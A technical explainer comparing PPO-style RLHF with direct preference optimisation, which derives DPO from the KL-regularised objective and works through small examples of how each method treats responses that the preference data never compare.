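# Explicit and implicit rewards outside the preference data: PPO-style RLHF compared with DPO

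## Two ways to learn from preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it after training the model to predict the next word over a very large body of text and then fine-tuning it on written examples of good answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

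There are two standard ways to train a language model on preference comparisons. The older one trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the human judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. The second step usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), hence the name "PPO-style RLHF". The newer way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model's probabilities directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO and its relatives as solving the same problem with the same data, but with less computation and much simpler code.

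The two methods differ in how they treat answers that nobody compared. Even a one-line prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and a data set typically holds two. During PPO training, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, though the scores may be wrong. DPO generates nothing during training, so its signal comes only from the stored answers. But a model's probabilities must sum to one, so when a stored answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely, possibly including ones that no person has judged.

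Two practical questions depend on this. One is over-optimisation, the point at which further training on the objective makes the answers worse. The other is capability elicitation, training a model to do reliably what it can already do sometimes.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the rater preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser.

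To turn such labels into scores, both methods rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

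Here $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88% chance. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

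The assumption is strong because real preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the model unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, which is how large data sets are built, although they use it for most of their analysis.

An explicit reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that outputs such a score. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that produces a single number in place of a next-word prediction. Training minimises this loss over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs:

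$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training the reward model is ordinary classification. If the network scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss for that pair is 0.31; if it scores the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31. Training on each pair raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The trained network can score any text, including text unlike anything in the pairs.

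### The shared objective, and one step of PPO

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan would be to find the policy with the highest average score. In practice the objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training starts from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero when the two assign identical probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

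PPO is one way to maximize this objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, so its terms need redefining for text generation. Here the "state" $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the "action" $a_t$ is the next token, a word or part of one. One step runs as follows.

First, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. These are its own samples, drawn at its present stage of training.

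Second, the reward model scores each finished response. The standard method then subtracts the penalty, so the quantity to maximise is $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\theta$ are the policy's parameters.

Third comes the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than the policy's usual choice at that point. A score of 3 is good news on a prompt where the policy normally gets 1 and bad news where it normally gets 5. PPO therefore trains yet another network, the value function $V$, to predict the eventual reward from a half-written response. The surprise at each token is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, and the advantage adds up the present surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

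$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants between 0 and 1. If the value function predicted a low score and the response received a high one, most of the credit goes to the tokens where the prediction rose.

Fourth, the policy changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the updated policy gives to a token, divided by the probability that it had when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises

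$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12 and gains nothing beyond that. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. The clip matters because PPO reuses each batch for several rounds of updates, and without a limit those rounds can overshoot badly. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty (one task with a very poor result pulled that average below zero).

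After the update, the algorithm discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip limits how far each step moves it from the policy just before that step, while the KL penalty applies throughout the run and measures distance from the reference policy. If $\beta$ is low, many small clipped steps can still move the policy far from the reference.

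### Deriving DPO

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, known well before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues took that solution and ran it backwards.

Take any reward $r$ and write the KL term out as an average over the policy's own responses. The objective becomes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

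$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the expression to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

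Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, it assigns about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so the response that was least likely under the reference policy becomes the most likely.

For a real language model this formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The next move is to solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

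$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the corresponding true reward (0, 1 and 2) by $\log Z$, which is 0.77.

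$Z(x)$ is still there, and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Nothing in this formula requires a reward network. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write its implicit reward as $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The same classification loss as before then yields DPO:

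$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Computing it takes four probabilities per pair: winner and loser, under the policy and under the reference. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

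Each update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Once the winner's implicit reward is four points higher than the loser's, the weight has fallen to about 0.02. The weighting seems necessary, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the language model could degenerate.

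Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can express the same preferences and optimal policies as free-standing ones, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member in the implicit form. The theorem applies to policies with unlimited flexibility, which no finite network has.

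A close relative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), keeps the log-ratios and changes the loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption and the overfitting that comes with it when one response wins every recorded comparison. In the form that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives, each pair contributes

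$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between winner and loser grows; the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises on either side.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

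PPO-style RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, and in the idealised case they lead to the same optimal policy. Azar and colleagues show that this holds if the Bradley-Terry model is true of the raters and the average covers the full population of comparisons rather than a sample.

Swamy and colleagues prove a version for finite data sets, with conditions that are easier to compare with practice. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, both methods must find the exact optimum of their losses, and the optimum must be a policy that the network can represent. Sharing an architecture does not by itself satisfy the first condition. An explicit reward model typically has the same body as the language model, but it processes the complete response and outputs one number, whereas an implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities.

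Lists of such conditions often include enough data and full coverage, where coverage is how well the data include the responses a policy might produce. Swamy and colleagues' result that the two methods share the same *set* of optimal policies requires neither, but that set can contain many policies. When the comparisons connect all the responses the reference policy could give, only one optimal policy is left, and with enough comparisons it reflects what the raters prefer rather than accidents of the sample. Azar and colleagues need a similar condition for IPO, proving that the optimum is unique if the data and the reference policy cover the same responses. Where coverage has gaps, many rewards fit the data equally well, and the two methods may arrive at different ones.

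### Two choices, four combinations

Choosing between PPO and DPO involves two decisions. The first is whether to represent the reward in a separate network or in the policy's own probabilities. The second is whether to train on responses sampled from the current policy (on-policy sampling) or on responses collected beforehand (offline training). A developer can combine either form of reward with either source of responses.

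| | The policy's own samples | A fixed data set |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit reward** | PPO-style RLHF | Advantage-weighted regression |
| **Implicit reward** | Online DPO, online IPO | DPO, IPO |

The top right cell is the least familiar. Swamy and colleagues remark that it is not immediately clear how to use a reward model in offline preference training. One candidate from reinforcement learning is advantage-weighted regression, a 2019 method that Rafailov and colleagues cite among the earlier work behind their closed-form solution. It raises the probability of each stored response with a weight that grows exponentially with the response's advantage. It has always been much less popular than DPO in language-model work.

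Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, give the clearest example of the bottom left cell. They train with the IPO loss twice, with identical settings. In the offline run, the pairs come from a fixed data set. In the online run, the current policy writes both responses, and a preference model, a separate network trained on the original human comparisons, labels the new pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also describe iterative forms of DPO that use a learned reward model. So an "implicit reward" method with fresh samples often uses an explicit learned model to judge them. It belongs in the bottom row because of the loss that updates the policy.

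PPO and DPO are at opposite corners of the table. If one outperforms the other, the cause could be the separate reward model, the fresh samples, or an interaction between the two, and the result alone doesn't show which. An experiment that compares methods within one row or column can, because it changes only one of these factors.

A fixed dataset can also be close to or far from what the policy would write. In the textbook version of DPO, the pairs come from the reference policy, so training at least begins with responses like the policy's own. Developers often reuse public data instead. For their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries by a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used pairs from an unknown large model and built a substitute reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch.

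The source of the responses can even change which policy is optimal. In IPO, the optimal policy favours a response according to its average chance of being preferred to another response drawn from the sampling distribution, so a different distribution can give a different optimum, even with unlimited data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this property to separate the effect of sampling from that of the reference policy. DPO's optimum does not depend on the sampling distribution if the Bradley-Terry model is true, because the average reward of the sampled responses is then a constant, which does not affect the optimum.

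### Prompts without labels

Each term in the DPO loss needs a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so DPO can't learn from a prompt alone. Once the reward model exists, PPO needs only prompts, because the policy generates the responses and the reward model scores them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, InstructGPT. Its reward model learned from labellers' rankings on 33,000 prompts, and PPO then ran on another 31,000 prompts "without any human labels". The first comparisons of DPO with PPO also differed in this way. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO used additional unlabelled Reddit posts and DPO did not.

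The extra prompts add no human judgement. Tang and colleagues stress that an online method's reward model learns from the same comparisons that an offline method trains on directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the environment usually supplies the true reward. When the reward model scores a new answer to a new prompt, it extrapolates from those comparisons. A developer can add human judgement by having people label the improved policy's answers and then retraining the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparison data still came from the supervised models that preceded PPO.

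## Theory: what preference comparisons leave undetermined

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 1. Raters have compared A with B many times and preferred A in 75% of cases. Nobody has compared C with either.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference means that A's reward is $\ln 3$ (about 1.1 points) higher than B's. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards have the same gap:

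$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{0.5} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{0.4} = \ln 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(A) = 3.75\,\pi(B)$$

The data impose no other condition. For any $t$ above 0 and up to about 0.21, the policy $(3.75t,\; t,\; 1-4.75t)$ has the same minimal loss, so C can have any probability from zero to almost one. More comparisons of A with B would only make the 75% figure more precise.

The same comparisons also require an explicit reward model to score A $\ln 3$ above B but let it give C any score. If it scores C equal to B, the KL-regularised objective has its optimum at (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). If it scores C $\ln 31$ (about 3.4 points) above B, the optimum moves to (0.30, 0.08, 0.62). In both policies A is 3.75 times as likely as B, so both also minimise the DPO loss.

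The two methods treat C differently during training. The reference policy generates C 10% of the time, so an early PPO batch of 100 responses contains about ten copies of C. The reward model scores them, and PPO raises or lowers C's probability based on the score, even if the score is wrong. DPO doesn't generate C during training, and its loss doesn't use C's implicit reward.

### Which solution training reaches

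The simplest policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and turns the three logits into probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between A's logit and B's, so gradient descent raises A's logit by 0.55, lowers B's by 0.55, and leaves C's unchanged, ending near (0.72, 0.19, 0.08). C's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08 only because the three probabilities must sum to one, not because of any evidence about C. With a reference policy of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the same procedure would end at (0.24, 0.63, 0.14), and C's probability would rise for the same reason.

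An explicit reward model could be equally simple, a table of three scores that all start at zero. Training would move A's score to 0.55 and B's to −0.55 and leave C's at zero. The optimal policy for those scores is again (0.72, 0.19, 0.08), so the two methods agree exactly in this simple case.

The stakes depend on C's true reward. The table below gives the value of the KL-regularised objective under the true reward, with B's true reward set to zero.

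| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Value if C is as good as B | Value if C is $\ln 31$ better than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| DPO with free logits | 0.72, 0.19, 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| PPO, reward model scores C equal to B | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.69 (optimal) | 0.86 |
| PPO, reward model scores C $\ln 31$ above B | 0.30, 0.08, 0.62 | −0.52 | 1.61 (optimal) |

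DPO does nearly as well as possible if C is ordinary but misses most of the available gain if C is excellent. PPO reaches the optimum if its reward model scores C accurately, but does far worse than the untrained policy if the reward model scores C much too high.

A real network can't adjust each response's logit independently, because each parameter affects many responses. Suppose one parameter governs how many worked examples an answer contains, and that B has none, A has one and C has two. Fitting the preference for A over B multiplies A's weight by 3 and C's by 9, and the probabilities of A, B and C become (0.54, 0.14, 0.32). If C had three worked examples, its weight would be multiplied by 27 and the probabilities would be (0.33, 0.09, 0.59). Both policies fit the comparisons perfectly, but the second makes A less likely than before training, although raters preferred it to B.

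*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO on a bag-of-words policy, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order. The paper proves that DPO moves this policy's probability away from the preferred response and towards sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one. If raters preferred "a good film" to "a bad film", DPO would favour "good good good".

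Shared parameters can also help. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe a case with three responses whose features lie on a straight line, with data covering only the first two. If the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, a linear model learns from the comparisons that reward rises by 4.5 points per step along the line, and extends this to the third response. DPO then correctly makes the unseen best response more likely and both observed ones less likely. The example as printed gives the unseen response the lowest reward, so its two reward weights have to be swapped for the argument to work.

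They tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and an online method with an explicit reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was among the other 50. They then removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of which appeared in the comparisons. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, whose quality was arbitrary. Plain gradient descent on free logits from a uniform start can only lower that half's total probability, so some detail of the parametrisation or the optimiser presumably caused the rise.

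### The same gap in a full data set

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) make the argument with linear algebra in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They represent the policy as a vector with one entry, $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for each possible pair of prompt and response. A comparison is a row with +1 at the winner, −1 at the loser and zeros elsewhere, and the loss depends on the policy only through the products of these rows with the vector. There are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, so many changes to the vector leave every product, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

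In the A, B, C example there is one row, (1, −1, 0). Subtracting the same amount from the log-probabilities of A and B leaves the product unchanged, and raising C restores the total probability to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many minimisers put weight on unseen responses if two conditions hold: some change to the log-probabilities of the compared responses leaves the product unchanged, and each prompt has at least one response outside the data. The first condition always holds, because each row adds up to zero and a uniform shift of all the compared responses therefore has no effect on the product. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one and suggest conflicting labels as a way to satisfy it. Conflicting labels aren't needed for that, but they do give the loss a finite minimum.

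To test whether training ends at such solutions, they built a small decision tree with three actions at each step. They trained a recurrent network to imitate one path, then trained it on a single preference for that path over another, using DPO, IPO or a third offline loss, SLiC. All three losses moved substantial probability onto some paths outside the pair. This is about as hard as such a test can be, because the network had only one comparison to learn from.

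More data of the same kind would not close the gap. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, consider an unlimited number of comparisons between responses drawn from some data-collecting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$. Their lemma states that the DPO minimiser then gets the ratio between any two covered responses exactly right:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}$$

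Responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ never produces do not enter the loss, so the loss does not determine their probabilities. For DPO to converge to the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ must be finite for every response. This requirement is demanding because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response the reference policy could produce. Xiong and colleagues make a similar criticism of PPO, whose reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data.

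### When every label points the same way

When raters disagree about A and B, a stronger penalty (larger $\beta$) keeps the policy closer to the reference ratio of 1.25. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, the optimal ratio $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$ is $1.25 \times 3^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.2 at $\beta = 2$, 3.75 at $\beta = 1$ and 11.25 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Preference data usually have one label per pair, however, so in the record the winner has won every time. The DPO loss for the example then becomes

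$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)/0.4}{\pi(A)/0.5}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss falls towards zero as B's probability falls towards zero for every positive $\beta$, so the strength of the penalty doesn't change the optimum. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero optimises the loss whatever the probability of the preferred one, so (0.01, 0, 0.99) is as good a solution as (0.99, 0, 0.01).

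An explicit reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and an unlimited gap would overwhelm any KL penalty. In practice, developers have more ways to intervene, since they can stop the reward model's training early and clip or normalise its scores before PPO uses them.

IPO's fixed target margin solves half of the problem. With $\tau = 1$, the optimum in the example has $\pi(A) = 2.06\,\pi(B)$, even if A wins every comparison. However, $\pi(C)$ is still undetermined.

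There is some evidence that $\beta$ matters more in practice than this argument implies. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ on a summarisation data set, using Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, $\beta$ clearly affected the KL divergence under DPO, IPO and SLiC, although IPO generally stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$. These results are compatible with the argument because the runs stopped long before the optimum. To bring the loss in the example down to 0.01, the policy must shift the odds between A and B by a factor of about 100 at $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{20}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still influences how far the policy has moved at any given stopping point.

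### Are PPO's solutions a subset of DPO's?

The best-known theoretical case against DPO is a theorem by Xu and colleagues about two sets of policies. The first contains every policy obtained by fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then optimising the KL-regularised objective exactly. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. According to the theorem, the first set is a proper subset of the second, so DPO can find every solution that PPO can, including those that exploit errors in the reward model, as well as some that PPO cannot.

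The first half of the proof follows from the derivation of DPO. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward model has an implicit reward that fits the comparisons equally well, so this policy also minimises the DPO loss.

Xu and colleagues show that DPO has solutions that PPO does not, using three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss because it gives the rejected response probability zero. PPO's solution is (1, 0, 0). It can never give the third response any probability, because the optimal policy only multiplies the reference probabilities by weights, and the third response's reference probability is zero.

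This counterexample works only because the reference policy gives a response zero probability. A language model with an ordinary softmax output gives every response some probability, however small. With such a reference policy, Swamy and colleagues' result implies that the two sets coincide, provided that the reward model can represent every implicit reward. One bad solution in the A, B, C example is (0.075, 0.02, 0.905). A reward model that scored the three responses −1.90, −3.00 and 2.20 would fit the 75% preference perfectly and would lead PPO to exactly this policy. With full support, the methods therefore differ in which member of the shared set training picks.

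A weaker form of the theorem still holds if reward models produce only moderate scores. Suppose C's reference probability is one in a billion. For C to reach a probability of 0.9 at $\beta = 1$, a reward model would have to score it about 22 points above A, which is an implausible error. DPO's implicit reward is not naturally limited to moderate scores. A smaller penalty weakens the protection for reward models too, since at $\beta = 0.1$ an error of 2.2 points would be enough.

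Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, small networks for the policy and the reward model, and comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses above the reference level, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty. The theorem's extra solutions cannot explain the result, because the reference probability was 0.11, not zero. The simulation shows, on one very small problem, that training can lead to different members of the same set.

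### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues object to the counterexample for other reasons, because it lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount and assumes that one response always wins, which would require an infinite reward gap under Bradley-Terry. They ask whether DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is accurate on responses like those in the data. Their answer uses two definitions of coverage, both for the textbook case in which the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset.

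Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

If the reference policy of the running example had written the stored pairs, the constant would be 10, because a policy that always answers C gives C ten times its reference probability. For long texts the constant is enormous. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one in a thousand under the reference policy, has a reference probability of $10^{-300}$, so a policy that always produces this response multiplies its probability by $10^{300}$.

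Partial coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most some budget $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$. The constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be much smaller.

They prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces only two of three responses, and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are each 0.1 too low. At $\beta = 1$, the two probabilities then sum to $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. A similar construction works for IPO.

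This is a better counterexample than Xu and colleagues', since the reward is almost right wherever there are data. It still needs a response with zero reference probability. For a language model that gives every text some probability, the relevant results are the upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the optimal policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

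Here $J$ is the KL-regularised objective under the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses like those in the data. If the constant multiplying this error is $10^{300}$, even a small error on such responses guarantees little. DPO may still do well when the upper bound is that large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Online RLHF gets the smaller constant because its policy cannot move arbitrarily far. If no learned score exceeds $R'$ in size, moving from the reference policy to any other can raise the average score by at most $2R'$. The optimal policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy does, so its penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ cannot be more than that gain:

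$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Song and colleagues concede that without a bound on the scores, online RLHF would fail on the same example, because the reward model could give an uncovered response an unlimited score. They defend assuming a bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise explicit rewards, but have no comparable way to cap an implicit reward, which is a log-ratio of probabilities, over all responses.

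The other factor is where training measures the KL divergence. Estimating it requires samples from the current policy, which PPO-style RLHF draws during training. If the policy in the running example has moved 60% of its probability to C, about 60% of its samples will be C, and each adds a log-ratio of $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, to the KL penalty. DPO computes log-ratios only for A and B, so its loss does not reflect the drift towards C.

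Even a bounded KL divergence gives only weak protection. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL budget of 5 that gives a response probability 0.1 could have raised that probability by a factor of up to $e^{50}$. They therefore have to assume that $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$ is reasonably small. Later summaries sometimes overstate the result. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and say that online methods need only that. Song and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of every policy within the KL budget, and they conjecture that covering only the optimal one would not be enough.

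### Settling the undetermined part

If the comparisons leave C undetermined, a rule chosen in advance can settle it during training. The rule in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues based on their analysis, is to stay close to the reference policy. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and adds a KL penalty estimated on those samples. The samples need no labels or scores, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

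In the running example, HyPO with a small penalty yields the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the comparisons, about (0.70, 0.19, 0.11). That leaves C near its original probability of 0.10. HyPO prevents large changes that no comparison supports, but it provides no information about whether C is good.

In 2024 summarisation experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5% after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%. When the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained on general chat data, DPO lowered the model's score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the two methods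 differed by 0.2 points on average.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the indeterminacy to DPO's loss, which uses only a simplified version of a regularising term. The full term fixes the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the same baseline for all unseen and tied responses, and places the labelled responses relative to that baseline. Computing the term exactly would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

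A more cautious rule is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward. The penalty is larger for responses unlike those in the data. Xiong and colleagues derive versions for both PPO and DPO. They show that if rewards are linear in known features, one version yields, with high probability, a policy at least as good as the reference, however poor the data's coverage. However, pessimistic training tends to suppress C even when C is the best response available.

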